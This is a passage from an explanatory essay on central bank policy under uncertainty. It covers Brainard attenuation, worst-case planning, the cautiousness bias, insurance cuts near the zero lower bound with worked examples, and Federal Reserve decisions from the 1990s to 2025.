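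The main objection to worst-case planning is that the answer depends heavily on which possibilities the policymaker considers, as Brainard's own problem shows. In the earlier example, where each unit of policy closes either 0.5 or 1.5 units of a gap of 10, Brainard's response of 8 could miss by 6. A response of 10 misses by 5 in either case, so a worst-case planner chooses the full 10, with no attenuation.

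Now suppose the effect could be anywhere between −0.5 and 2.5, which has the same midpoint but includes the possibility that policy backfires. A response of 10 could then widen the gap to 15, and any response could make things worse than doing nothing. Under worst-case planning, the best choice is therefore to do nothing, whereas with the narrower range it was a full response. Montiel Olea and colleagues' minimax rule leads to doing nothing for a similar reason.

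Published results vary in the same way. In *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that robust control does not always call for aggressive policy. Barlevy's later survey, *Robustness and macroeconomic policy* (2011), makes the same point about worst-case planning in general. *Monetary Policy Attenuation as Robust Response to Misspecified Dynamics* gives an example from a model of the US economy in which the policymaker may be wrong about how the economy moves over time. The rules that protect best against the worst case in that model are less aggressive.

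The data often don't determine where the range should end, either. Vansteenberghe cites one careful estimate of how slowly firms change their prices, where the data are consistent with a range of values that is "unbounded from above". Someone therefore has to choose the worst case the bank will plan for, and that choice may decide the policy.

### When people expect the central bank to do too little

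In Brainard's model, the size of the gap doesn't depend on how the policymaker usually responds. But a central bank's usual response affects how much inflation firms expect, and firms that expect higher inflation raise their prices by more. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, add this effect to Brainard's model and find that the gain from caution can disappear.

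In Brainard's example, the gap is 10 and the bank closes only 80% of any gap because it is unsure of its tool's effect. If the shock is a surprise, the bank expects to close 8 and leave 2. If firms see the shock coming and know how the bank behaves, they add the expected 2 to their prices, and the gap becomes 12. The bank would then close 9.6 and leave 2.4, but firms foresee this too, so the gap becomes 12.4, and so on. The gap settles at 12.5, of which the bank closes 10 and leaves 2.5.

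The bank ends up applying the 10 units it was reluctant to apply and still misses its target, with an expected penalty of about 31. If firms had known that it would respond in full, the gap would have stayed at 10 and the expected penalty would have been 25. Brainard's formula gives an expected penalty of 20, but only if expectations don't change.

Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. It arises when a central bank decides afresh at each meeting and takes people's expectations as given. Closing 80% of the gap is then the best choice, but the gap is larger because people expect the bank to choose this. A bank that could commit in advance would respond fully to shocks that people foresee and reduce only its response to surprises. If the bank can't commit, society would do better to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though that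 person would overreact to surprises.

In practice people take time to notice what the bank is doing. Dupraz and colleagues simulate this with a shock that calls for lower interest rates, in an economy where 25% of firms update their information every three months. The bank weakens its response by 25%. At first it cuts rates less than a bank that ignored uncertainty would, and inflation falls below target. As firms notice, they expect lower inflation, which lowers inflation further and forces the bank to keep cutting rates. Real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) end up as low as they would have been without the caution, but inflation stays further below target.

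If firms look ahead when they set prices, the pressure is immediate, and the longer the shock lasts, the less room the bank has for caution. Under the same 80% rule, with firms that weigh next quarter's inflation almost as heavily as this quarter's, the bank makes about 89% of the full adjustment in real rates if half of the shock carries over each quarter, and about 97% if 90% carries over.

In these models, however, a cautious bank never moves real rates by more than a bank that ignores uncertainty. Expectations can therefore remove the reason to do less than that bank, but they don't justify doing more. The cautious bank's policy rate can still move further, because it has to offset the change in expected inflation, so a bank that is too cautious about cutting can reach the lower bound when a bolder one would not have.

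The mechanism also requires people to foresee both the shock and the bank's weak response, and to react in ways that make the original problem worse. If any of these conditions fails, Brainard's advice still holds. In a shorter account, *A pitfall of cautiousness*, the same economists acknowledge that their model is too stylised to estimate how much harm caution does.

### How central bankers now describe the exceptions

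In his April 2024 speech *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson (2024) uses the term "anti-attenuation" for applying "stronger monetary medicine" than a central bank would if it ignored uncertainty. Policymakers who can't assign probabilities to the outcomes they fear should often do this. When it is unclear how long inflation will persist, the approaches with and without probabilities both tend to lead to a stronger response, to stop inflation from becoming embedded in people's expectations. The same is true in crises, partly because the policy rate may soon reach its lower bound.

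Jefferson says the best response is "context specific" and can change over time. One example in his speech favours waiting. In the late 1990s, unemployment was unusually low and many at the Fed expected inflation to rise. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the data showed, and kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting. Inflation fell below 2% in 1997 and 1998, and the Fed raised its rate only once.

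When Jefferson spoke, inflation was 2.7%, down from 4.4% a year earlier, but recent readings had been higher than expected. Even so, Jefferson did not call for raising the policy rate further. He would instead keep it at its existing, restrictive level for longer if inflation proved more persistent than expected. Policymakers can therefore strengthen their response by extending a restrictive policy as well as by tightening it.

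Fed economists Chung, Jones and colleagues (2025) have since made a similar distinction in *Implications of Inflation Dynamics for Monetary Policy Strategies*. They find that a central bank may let inflation depart from its target after some supply shocks, but should be ready to respond forcefully and quickly if the inflationary shock is large or if expectations risk drifting from the target. The Fed's approach may change again, though. Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework* reports that in June 2026 the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, announced a task force to re-examine how it understands and responds to inflation.

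The Fed's behavior under uncertainty still looks more like Brainard's advice. Ferrara finds that when economic forecasts are less certain, the Fed changes interest rates less in response to a given change in inflation or economic activity. Shocks to demand then cause larger swings in inflation and unemployment. Ferrara attributes the Fed's milder response to unreliable data, which can make such a response the best one, so these results don't show that the Fed is making a mistake. The measure of uncertainty is also broad, so the results don't show how the Fed responds when it is mainly unsure about persistence.

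## Acting early when interest rates are near their lower bound

Brainard's formula assumes that a central bank can always apply as much policy as it wants. This assumption fails near the lower bound, because the bank may run out of room to cut the policy rate if the economy slumps. Giving too little stimulus today can therefore leave a problem that the bank can't fix later, whereas if it gives too much and the economy overheats, it can usually fix the problem by raising the rate as far as it needs to.

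The Federal Reserve faced this choice in early 2015, when it was considering its first rate rise after keeping its policy rate near zero since December 2008. If it waited too long and inflation picked up, it could raise the rate faster, but if it moved too soon and the economy weakened, it could only cut the rate back to near zero. *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound* (Evans, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the Fed should wait until it was highly certain that growth would last and inflation was returning to target. The paper used the usual squared penalty, which counts misses in both directions equally, so the asymmetry in its argument comes entirely from the lower bound on interest rates.

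### A worked example of insurance

Suppose the economy will need either 0 or 3 units of stimulus tomorrow, with equal probability. The policy rate is so low that the central bank will be able to supply only 1 unit then. The bank can also supply e units today. The economy doesn't need them yet, so they carry a penalty of e², but they will still have their full effect tomorrow.

Without a lower bound, the best e would be zero, because the bank could wait to see what the economy needed and then supply exactly that. With the bound, waiting does no harm if the economy turns out to need nothing. The bank can then raise the rate to remove any extra stimulus left over from today. But if the economy needs 3 units, the bank can add only 1 to the e units already there, which leaves a shortfall of 2 − e. So

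expected penalty = e² + ½(2 − e)²

This is lowest when e is 2/3, and the expected penalty is then 1.33, compared with 2 if the bank does nothing today.

The average need is 1.5 units. If the bank knew the need would be 1.5, the shortfall would be 0.5 − e and the best e would be only 0.25. Uncertainty around the same average makes the best insurance more than twice as large. The spread matters here, unlike under certainty equivalence, because a need of 0 brings no benefit to offset the harm from a need of 3.

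Now suppose that the bank is also unsure how strongly its extra stimulus works. Each unit is equally likely to have an effect of 0 or 2, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Today's overshoot is then either 0 or 2e, so its average penalty is 2e² instead of e². The uncertainty also adds e² to the average squared shortfall tomorrow:

expected penalty = 2e² + ½[(2 − e)² + e²]

The best e falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Brainard's formula also halves the response for a tool with this mean and variance. The lower bound is a reason to act before the problem appears, while uncertainty about the multiplier still reduces the best amount of action, so the two rules can hold at the same time.

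The table shows how the best insurance changes with the room the bank will have tomorrow.

| Stimulus available tomorrow | Best e, effect known | Best e, effect uncertain | Expected penalty with no insurance | Expected penalty with best e, effect known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

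A central bank with 3 units of room to cut rates can meet any need that might arise, so it has no reason to act early. Even for a bank with no room at all, the best amount of early action leaves most of the possible shortfall uncovered, because acting early has drawbacks whether or not the slump comes.

### Why saving cuts for later doesn't work

Williams, in *Heeding Daedalus*, says the worst thing a central bank can do when the economy is weakening is to follow the common advice to "keep its powder dry" and save its few remaining rate cuts for a real emergency.

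A central bank that cuts its policy rate today can still set it just as low tomorrow. Suppose two central banks each have a policy rate of 2% and a lower bound of zero. One cuts to 1% now and to zero in six months, while the other holds at 2% for six months and then cuts straight to zero. The second bank announces a larger cut, but borrowing costs depend mainly on the level of the rate, which ends up at zero for both. The first bank has also had six months of cheaper borrowing, which matters because cuts work slowly.

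The worked example assumes that 1 unit will be available tomorrow whatever the bank does today. If today's stimulus came out of tomorrow's supply, each unit carried over would be one less unit that the bank could add. The shortfall would then be 2 for any choice of e, so the best e would be zero. Holding a tool in reserve is therefore good advice if using it leaves less for later, as might happen with AI restrictions if each one used up political support, but bad advice if the tool has a fixed limit.

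### How a future limit changes policy today

Evans and colleagues identify two reasons for looser policy today when a central bank might reach the lower bound later. They call one the expectations channel. Suppose the neutral rate next year is equally likely to be 3% or −1%. The bank can match a neutral rate of 3%, but if the neutral rate is −1% and the bank can't cut below zero, its policy rate will be a full point too high and the economy will slump. Households and firms know this, so they already spend less and raise prices by less. The bank has to cut rates today to offset this.

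On average, the policy rate in this example will be half a point too high next year. If the neutral rate could instead be 5% or −3%, its average would still be 1%, but the policy rate would on average be 1.5 points too high. Evans and colleagues prove that in their model, a wider spread around the same average always makes looser policy optimal today. How high the neutral rate might go makes no difference, because the bank can always raise its policy rate to match.

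The other reason is the buffer-stock channel, which the worked example illustrates. Output and inflation have momentum, so if a central bank pushes them up today, they will be higher tomorrow. This makes the bank less likely to reach the lower bound, and makes reaching it less harmful. In a speech about the Chicago Fed's *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound* (2015), Evans acknowledged that if the slump never comes, the economy overheats and the bank has to bring inflation back down.

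The same reasoning applies when the bank is unsure how weak the economy is now. Unreliable data can justify a milder response when rates are away from the lower bound, but Evans and colleagues find that more uncertainty about current slack calls for looser policy when rates are near it.

They then simulated each channel in a separate model, with settings chosen to match early 2015. They compared the best policy with a "naive" one, in which the bank responds to the current state of the economy but acts as if no more shocks will come.

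| | Expectations channel: best policy | Expectations channel: naive policy | Buffer-stock channel: best policy | Buffer-stock channel: naive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of first rate rise (median) | 3rd | 1st | 10th | 7th |
| Expected penalty | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Allowing for uncertainty delays the first rate rise by two or three quarters in both models. It reduces the expected penalty by about two thirds in the expectations model, but by only a few percent in the buffer-stock model.

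This difference matters because the buffer-stock channel may be the only one that is really insurance. In a comment published with Evans and colleagues' paper, the economist Johannes Wieland (not the Wieland whose model appears in earlier sections) argues that in the expectations channel, the bank is responding to an economy that is already weak. The buffer-stock channel is the only one in which the bank accepts a worse result in one possible future in exchange for a better one in another. If this is right, the channel that best fits the idea of insurance also has the smallest measured gain.

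Johannes Wieland suspects that the buffer-stock model exaggerates the case for insurance. The model assumes that 95% of any extra inflation carries over from one quarter to the next, but estimates that allow for people looking ahead put the share between zero and 50%. In the worked example, if only half of the extra stimulus carries over, the best e falls from 0.67 to 0.44 and the gain from insurance shrinks by two thirds, because less of the buffer is left when the slump arrives.

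### How often the limit matters

The value of insurance also depends on how often a central bank reaches the lower bound. *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era* (Reifschneider and Williams, 1999) gave an early and influential estimate of this frequency using FRB/US, a large model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. Each simulation covered 12,000 quarters, or 3,000 years, with random shocks like those of 1966 to 1995.

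The central bank in the model followed the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the policy rate at its neutral level when inflation is on target and output is at its sustainable level. The rule adds half a point for each point by which output is above that level, and one and a half points for each point by which inflation is above target. If the neutral rate is 2.5% after inflation and the inflation target is 2%, the policy rate averages about 4.5%, so the bank has about 4.5 points of room to cut on average.

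| Inflation target | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time at the lower bound | 14% | 9% | 5% | 1% | under 1% |
| Average length of a spell there, in quarters | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Typical swing in output (standard deviation, %) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

With an inflation target of 2%, the lower bound makes output only slightly less stable on average. That average includes the rare but much worse case of what Reifschneider and Williams call a deflationary trap. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the policy rate minus inflation. With the policy rate at zero and inflation at 1%, the real rate is −1%, which stimulates the economy. If prices are instead falling by 3% a year, the real rate is 3%. This is above the neutral level of 2.5%, so it slows the economy even though the policy rate can't go any lower. Spending then falls, prices fall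 faster, and the real rate rises further.

The trap is a nonlinear danger because, once the economy is in it, ordinary monetary policy can't stop the decline, and recovery has to come from somewhere else, such as government spending. Reifschneider and Williams had to build a government rescue into their simulations to prevent a complete collapse. The rescue was necessary about once in a thousand years with a 2% inflation target, and about once a century with a target of zero.

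These estimates were too optimistic. *Monetary Policy at the Zero Lower Bound* (Williams, 2014), by one of the same two economists, re-examined them after central banks had spent five years near the bound. Output per person in the United States fell by 3.7% in 2009. American data from 1958 to 2007 imply that a fall that large should happen about once in 430 years, and data from the calm period of 1983 to 2007 imply once in 33,000. But in 17 advanced economies between 1871 and 2012, excluding years of major wars, falls of at least that size happened about once every 19 years. Researchers had mostly used recent decades because the data were better, so they underestimated how often a central bank would need to cut rates further than it could.

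Williams's 2009 paper *Heeding Daedalus* estimates how the Fed's lack of room to cut interest rates affected the US economy. It starts from professional forecasts from August 2009 and asks what would have happened if the Fed had been able to cut its policy rate by four more percentage points at the start of that year. Over four years, the economy would have produced about $1.8 trillion more. By the end of 2012, unemployment would have been 5.9% instead of 7.3%, and inflation 2.3% instead of 2.0%.

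This is the loss from not having the tool, which is larger than the loss earlier cuts could have prevented. A central bank can cut early as insurance only if it sees the danger coming. Williams notes that forecasters began to expect the Fed to reach the lower bound only very late in 2008, when output was already falling fast. At the start of September 2008, they still expected the policy rate to stay at 2% or above.

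### Do early cuts help?

Adam and Billi, in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Discretion with a Zero Bound*, find that a central bank should cut interest rates faster after a bad shock than it would if there were no lower bound. They call this "pre-emptive easing" and find that the effect is large enough to matter in a model fitted to the United States. The reason is the expectations channel. When people fear that the bank will run out of room to cut, they spend less in advance, which makes the shock worse.

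A later version, *Discretionary Monetary Policy and the Zero Lower Bound on Nominal Interest Rates* (Adam and Billi, 2005), shows that early cuts are only a partial remedy. The central bank's cuts bring interest rates to the lower bound sooner. Once rates are there, people expect a deeper slump, which weakens the economy further and calls for still earlier cuts. After a rare, severe shock, output in the model falls about 8% below its efficient level.

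If the bank could make a believable promise to keep rates low after the recovery and let inflation rise for a while, real interest rates would be lower during the slump and output would fall by less than 2%. The lower bound therefore strengthens the case for early action most when a bank can't make such promises believable.

Others have found that early cuts sometimes achieve little. Reifschneider and Roberts (2004), in *Monetary Policy Strategies for Limiting the Consequences of the Zero Bound*, used the FRB/US model to simulate a single large fall in consumer spending that would keep the policy rate at zero for four years. Cutting to zero as fast as possible hardly reduced the slump, because the rate would have reached zero within three quarters under the normal rule anyway. When they ran the model with many different shocks, however, a standing policy of moving quickly made spells at the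 lower bound noticeably rarer and milder. This may be because early cuts help when a slump builds slowly but add little when it arrives all at once.

Responding more forcefully to both booms and slumps can also backfire, so the lower bound is a reason for forceful cuts but not for forceful policy in general. Williams tested versions of the Taylor rule that respond up to three times as strongly to output, assuming large shocks and a low neutral rate. With an inflation target of 2%, the strongest version reduced the typical swing in output from 3.3% to 2.9%, about what it would be with no lower bound. With a target of 1%, it increased the typical swing from 3.7% to 4.9%, probably because the central bank raised rates sharply in good times but often had no room to cut them as sharply in bad ones.

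### Bond purchases and promises as substitutes

Evans and colleagues note that the case for insurance would disappear if a central bank at the lower bound had another tool that worked as well as cutting the rate. The main candidate is buying large amounts of government bonds, which pushes down long-term interest rates.

Research summarised in Williams' 2014 paper suggests that $600 billion of asset purchases by the Fed lowers long-term rates about as much as cutting the policy rate by 0.75 to 1 percentage point. At that ratio, replacing four percentage points of cuts would take between $2.4 trillion and $3.2 trillion of purchases. The effect of purchases on the wider economy is also at least twice as uncertain as that of ordinary rate cuts.

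An unreliable substitute for rate cuts reduces the need to act early but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the bank in the worked example can buy unlimited bonds tomorrow, but the effect of each unit purchased has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Under Brainard's formula, the bank should then use purchases to close half of any shortfall, which halves the penalty in the bad case. The best e falls from 0.67 to 0.4. If the variance were only 0.25, the best e would be 0.18.

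Bond purchases may also be easier to use up than rate cuts. Evans and colleagues suggest that the benefits of these purchases may shrink and the drawbacks grow as the central bank's holdings increase, and that a policy with wide support at first can become hard to extend. This gives the bank some reason to save bond purchases for later, but a stronger reason not to depend on them.

Williams warns against holding interest rate cuts in reserve, while his 2013 argument for moderation applies to a different tool, bond purchases.

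A central bank can also promise to keep rates low for longer. Reifschneider and Williams propose that it keep count of the cuts it couldn't make and make up for them by holding the rate down after the economy has recovered. In their simulations, this removes most of the harm from the lower bound. Taylor (1999), in *Comments on "Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era"*, objects that the promise works only if people believe it. Once the economy has recovered, the bank will be tempted to raise rates as usual, and because such episodes are rare, it will have had few chances to prove that it won't.

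In a simulation by Reifschneider and Roberts, a central bank lost much of the benefit of promising to keep rates low when people correctly expected it to start raising them two quarters too early. Cutting early doesn't depend on such a promise in the same way, because people can already see the lower rate.

### Could a large cut cause alarm?

A sudden large rate cut may lead people to conclude that the central bank has seen bad news about the economy that they haven't. They might then spend less and bring on the slump the bank was trying to prevent. The models above can't test this because they assume households and firms already know as much about the economy as the bank does, so a cut reveals nothing new.

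The worked example suggests that if alarm reliably cancelled half the effect of each cut, the bank would need a larger cut to get the same insurance. If the size of the alarm were unpredictable, it would add to multiplier uncertainty, and the bank should cut less, as when e falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The bank would be better off not cutting at all only if alarm usually did more harm than the cut did good.

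Clear explanation may help to limit public alarm at a sudden rate cut. Williams warns that the public may misread a central bank that departs from its usual behaviour near the lower bound, and recommends that the bank publish the path it expects its policy rate to follow. Later experience gives this advice some indirect support. Until mid-2011, forecasters kept expecting the Fed to raise rates within about a year, despite its vague statements that rates would stay low. In August 2011, the Fed said that rates would probably stay near zero at least until mid-2013, and expectations shifted at once. The evidence is indirect because this episode concerned how long rates would stay low, rather than how the public reacts to a sudden cut.

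### When insurance leads to later excess

In the worked example, the bank can remove the extra stimulus as soon as it turns out to be unnecessary. If the bank leaves the excess in place for another period, the best e falls from 0.67 to 0.5. If the excess doubles before the bank removes it, the best e is only 0.29. The case for extra stimulus as insurance therefore depends on the bank's willingness to withdraw it.

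Evans and colleagues tested this by simulating a burst of inflation just before the bank had planned to raise its rate. The bank raised the rate sooner, and inflation rose only mildly. But their models include no penalty for changing rates quickly. When they presented the paper, the economist David Romer doubted that the Fed would act so promptly, since it had not done so for a long time. Martin Baily asked why economists had spent so much of the 1970s and 1980s studying inflation if it was so easy to control. Evans replied that the Fed had moved quickly before. According to the paper, it raised its policy rate by three points between February 1994 and February 1995.

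Promises to keep rates low carry a similar risk. Hebden and Lopez-Salido find that under policies that make up for past shortfalls, the economy is more likely to overheat, with inflation temporarily above target.

Long periods of low rates may also encourage people to borrow too much and pay too much for houses or shares, excesses that inflation figures can miss. Olivier Blanchard said at the same meeting that if low rates do create such financial risks, these would support the opposite of Evans and colleagues' conclusion. Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, added that a central bank that waits and then raises rates steeply could itself threaten financial stability by surprising people. Williams gives a similar warning about the $1.8 trillion estimate, because the extra cuts would have kept real interest rates below −5% for two years and might have fuelled another speculative boom and bust.

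Evans's answer was to control financial risk with other tools, such as requiring banks to hold more capital, and to use the policy rate to deal with inflation and unemployment. This works only if those tools are strong enough and regulators use them in time. Otherwise, cheap borrowing can lead to a financial crisis, and a central bank that keeps rates low to guard against one slump may make another more likely.

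## What central banks did, and what it cost

The Federal Reserve has followed both rules, sometimes within a few months. In June 2000 its staff expected inflation to rise even if the Fed raised its policy rate by another 0.75 percentage points. The Fed left the rate alone, partly because it didn't yet know how much its earlier rate increases would slow the economy. In January 2001, with the economy weakening fast, it cut the rate by one percentage point in a month, partly to stop the weakness from feeding on itself.

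### Risk management in the Fed's minutes

Evans and colleagues tried to measure how often such reasoning changed the Fed's decisions. They read the minutes of 128 meetings between 1993 and 2008, focusing on the paragraphs that explain each decision. For each meeting, they judged whether the Fed set its policy rate higher or lower than the staff forecast alone would imply, and whether the reason was uncertainty or insurance against a bad outcome.

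They found that uncertainty affected 31 decisions, about one in four, and insurance affected 14, about one in nine. The Fed usually set a lower rate than it otherwise would have, in 24 of the uncertainty cases and 11 of the insurance cases. But a lower rate can mean a weaker response, as when the Fed skipped a rise in June 2000, or a stronger one, as when it made an unusually large cut in January 2001. So we can tell from the totals that risk mattered, but not which of the two rules the Fed was following.

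The coding is also subjective, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They had a computer count the sentences that mention uncertainty or insurance, and the counts were almost unrelated to their own coding. In the March 2007 minutes, nearly a third of the sentences about policy mention uncertainty. Evans and colleagues still judged that it hadn't changed the decision, because the Fed had doubts about both growth and inflation, and these were reasons to move rates in opposite directions.

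They estimated the effect on interest rates by first working out how the Fed normally responds to its staff's forecasts, then adding the measures of risk. When uncertainty influenced a decision, it moved the rate the Fed was aiming for by about 0.4 percentage points. Because the Fed moves toward that rate gradually, the immediate effect was only 0.02 to 0.14 percentage points. The estimate for insurance was similar in size, but too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

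Some of this link comes from the method, because the readers were looking for meetings where the Fed seemed to depart from the forecast. Measures taken from financial markets and surveys avoid this problem, and several also show an effect. A typical rise in expected stock market volatility was associated with a target rate 0.43 percentage points lower than the forecasts implied. A typical rise in forecasters' uncertainty about inflation was associated with a target rate about 0.2 points higher.

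These results suggest that the Fed set policy to guard against whichever danger worried it more. They don't test Brainard's prediction that an uncertain central bank responds less to the same news. They are compatible with Ferrara's finding that the Fed does respond less, because a central bank can react mildly to ordinary news and still guard against a few serious dangers.

### Eight decisions compared

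| Decision | What policymakers knew | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1991–99 | Share and land prices had collapsed, but few people expected consumer prices to fall | Cut the policy rate from 6% to 0.5% by 1995, and to about zero in 1999 | Prices fell slowly, on and off, until about 2013 |
| US, 1996–98 | Unemployment was low and forecasters expected inflation to rise | Raised the rate once, by a quarter-point | Inflation fell |
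| US, autumn 1998 | Russia had defaulted and markets were in turmoil, but the US economy was still growing | Made three quarter-point cuts in seven weeks | Strong growth and a boom in technology shares |
| US, 2003 | The recovery was weak and inflation seemed to be near 1% | Cut the rate to 1% and held it there for a year | No deflation, but a housing boom and then a crash |
| US, 2007–08 | Mortgage losses were spreading while oil prices pushed up inflation | Cut from 5.25% to 2%, paused, then cut to near zero | A severe recession, with unemployment reaching 10% |
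| US, 2019 | Unemployment was below 4%, but trade disputes threatened growth | Made three quarter-point cuts | The pandemic arrived within months |
| US, 2021–22 | Inflation was above target, but most forecasters expected it to fade | Kept the rate near zero until March 2022 | Consumer price inflation reached 9.1%, and the policy rate passed 5% in 2023 |
| US, September 2025 | Hiring had slowed sharply and inflation was 2.7% | Made a quarter-point cut | A year later, unemployment was slightly lower and inflation about a point higher |

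### When waiting was right

Greenspan's resistance to rate rises in the late 1990s is probably the best-known case in which holding back was right. According to Powell's *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), forecasts of higher inflation were wrong because officials believed that unemployment had fallen below the level consistent with stable inflation. Current estimates suggest that the economy still had spare workers in 1996 and early 1997.

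The Fed had made the opposite mistake in the 1960s and 1970s. It thought unemployment was too high when the labour market was mostly tight, so it kept policy too loose, and inflation eventually reached double digits. Both errors came from relying on a number that nobody can observe directly.

Greenspan was right about productivity, but another reason for waiting was that the Fed would probably have had time to correct the mistake if he had been wrong. According to the minutes for July 1997, officials thought that any inflation would build slowly and that a small rate rise could reverse it. Powell adds that people's expectations of inflation were much more firmly anchored than in the 1970s.

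The Fed's attitude changed in the autumn of 1998, after Russia's default. Its staff predicted slower growth in 1999 but no recession, and assumed the Fed would cut the policy rate by 0.75 percentage points over three quarters. The Fed made the whole cut in seven weeks. The minutes describe the first step as "added insurance" against financial conditions worsening further.

Evans and colleagues are unsure how much of this was insurance, because the weaker forecast was itself a reason for lower rates. The Fed didn't begin to reverse the cuts until June 1999, and finished that November. By then markets had long since recovered. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, more than doubled between the last cut and its peak in March 2000. Enthusiasm for the internet would probably have produced a boom anyway, but the Fed was slow to withdraw its stimulus after the danger had passed.

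### Japan's deflation and the American housing boom

The Bank of Japan cut its policy rate by more than five percentage points in about four years in the early 1990s, a forceful response by ordinary standards. Federal Reserve economists led by Alan Ahearne concluded in 2002 that this was too little, because neither Japanese officials nor outside forecasters had seen deflation coming. They found little sign that monetary policy had become ineffective before prices began to fall. They advised central banks to provide more stimulus than their forecasts call for when inflation and interest rates are both near zero.

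Japan is an imperfect test of that advice. Bad loans burdened its banks for most of the decade, and the government raised the sales tax in 1997, so larger early interest rate cuts might not have been enough.

The Fed was already worried about the lower bound on interest rates in late 2001. Although its staff came to forecast only a modest recession after the attacks of 11 September, the Fed cut rates by half a point three times in two months. In the November minutes, officials warned that falling prices "could be difficult to counter" with the policy rate already so low. They thought that if the economy proved strong instead, they would welcome the need to raise rates and could do so in time.

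The same fear led the Fed to cut its rate to 1% in June 2003. It began raising the rate a year later, reaching 5.25% by June 2006 after 17 quarter-point increases. House prices had soared in the meantime.

John Taylor, whose rule for setting interest rates appears in the previous section, argued in 2007 that the Fed had kept rates far too low from 2002 to 2005. In Taylor's simulation, following the rule would have prevented much of the boom in house building. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, replied in 2010 that a version of the rule based on inflation forecasts gave rates close to those the Fed chose. Bernanke also noted that countries with looser monetary policy did not reliably have larger housing booms, and put more blame on weak regulation of mortgage lending.

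The Fed also overestimated the threat of deflation because its inflation data were wrong. Richard Fisher, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, said in 2006 that revised figures put inflation in that period about half a percentage point higher than the Fed had thought. He believed that the low rates the Fed had set to guard against deflation had amplified speculation in housing.

Powell observes that before the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, the signs of excess appeared mainly in financial markets, not in inflation.

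India's central bank relied on other tools during the same years. Its governor recalls in *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges* (Malhotra, 2026) that in 2002, when interest rates were falling, the bank made commercial banks build up a reserve in case rates rose again. Between 2005 and 2007 it tightened capital rules for loans on commercial property. The measures were unpopular, but Indian banks came out of the global crisis in relatively good shape. This fits Evans's argument that regulators, rather than interest rates, should deal with financial excess. The Indian rules came years before the crisis, which also shows how early regulators have to act.

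### A crisis that began slowly

BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026), citing Jefferson, describes the Fed as moving gradually at first in the financial crisis, then intervening overwhelmingly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. But the Fed had already cut its policy rate by 1.25 percentage points in nine days that January, and had lowered it to 2% by the end of April.

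The Fed then stopped cutting rates for more than five months, because rising oil prices had made inflation look like a serious danger too. On 16 September, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, it left the rate at 2%. It did not resume cutting until October, and it reached the lower bound by mid-December. It also lent huge sums to financial firms and began buying bonds.

Two arguments for forceful action can conflict, as they did during the pause. The risk of persistent inflation was a reason to raise rates, but the risk of a slump near the lower bound was a reason to cut them. Rate cuts in the summer of 2008 would probably have come too late to prevent the recession, because they work slowly.

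### Did guarding against the lower bound delay the response to inflation?

The Fed cut rates in 2019 as a precaution against a slump. Unemployment was low and inflation was slightly below target, so a little extra stimulus carried little risk. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, the Fed cut by another 1.5 points in two weeks and reached the lower bound. The 2019 cuts had left it less room, but the rate ended up where it would have without them. Nobody can tell whether those cuts would have prevented an ordinary slump, because the pandemic caused a very different one.

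In August 2020 the Fed adopted a new strategy, designed partly for conditions in which interest rates are often near their lower bound. After long periods of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a time. It would also no longer raise rates just because unemployment was low. In September it promised to keep its policy rate near zero until the labour market had recovered fully and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it for some time.

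Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021. The economists Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn argued in 2023 that the Fed's strategy and promise contributed to its late response. But most forecasters also expected the rise to be temporary, and the Bank of England, which had made no such promise, began raising rates only three months before the Fed.

The promise of low rates probably caused some of the delay, since such a promise works only if it stops a central bank from raising rates when it otherwise would. Breaking it in mid-2021 might have reduced inflation sooner but would have made the next such promise harder to believe. In August 2025, the Fed dropped the plan to make up for past shortfalls in inflation.

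Officials waited in 2021, as they had in 1997, but on weaker grounds. Inflation was already high, and only forecasts suggested that it would fall, whereas in 1997 it had been low and a rise was only forecast.

The damage was smaller than many economists had feared. Inflation fell quickly in 2023 while unemployment stayed below 4%, which supports the view that a central bank can correct overheating more easily than a slump at the lower bound. But wages had lagged behind prices for about two years, and the price level never came back down.

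### The path not taken

If a central bank cuts interest rates to guard against a slump and none comes, either the cut prevented one or it was unnecessary, and the two cases look the same afterwards. Suppose a cut reduces the chance of a slump in a given year from 20% to 10%. The chance of avoiding a slump would then be 90% with the cut and 80% without it, so one year without a slump is very weak evidence that the cut helped. Even eight such years in a row would be only about two and a half times as likely if the cuts worked as if they did nothing.

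Comparing years with and without insurance cuts doesn't solve the problem either. Central banks cut rates when they are worried, so slumps may follow cuts more often than they follow inaction, even if every cut helps. Well-known episodes are also a biased sample, because economists tend to study episodes that ended badly.

Taylor and Ahearne's group therefore used economic models to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. These estimates are only as reliable as the models, which differ on how strongly interest rates affect house prices or a banking system in trouble. Minutes instead let readers judge a decision by what officials knew at the time, and see whether they considered the danger that later occurred.

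### Powell's rule

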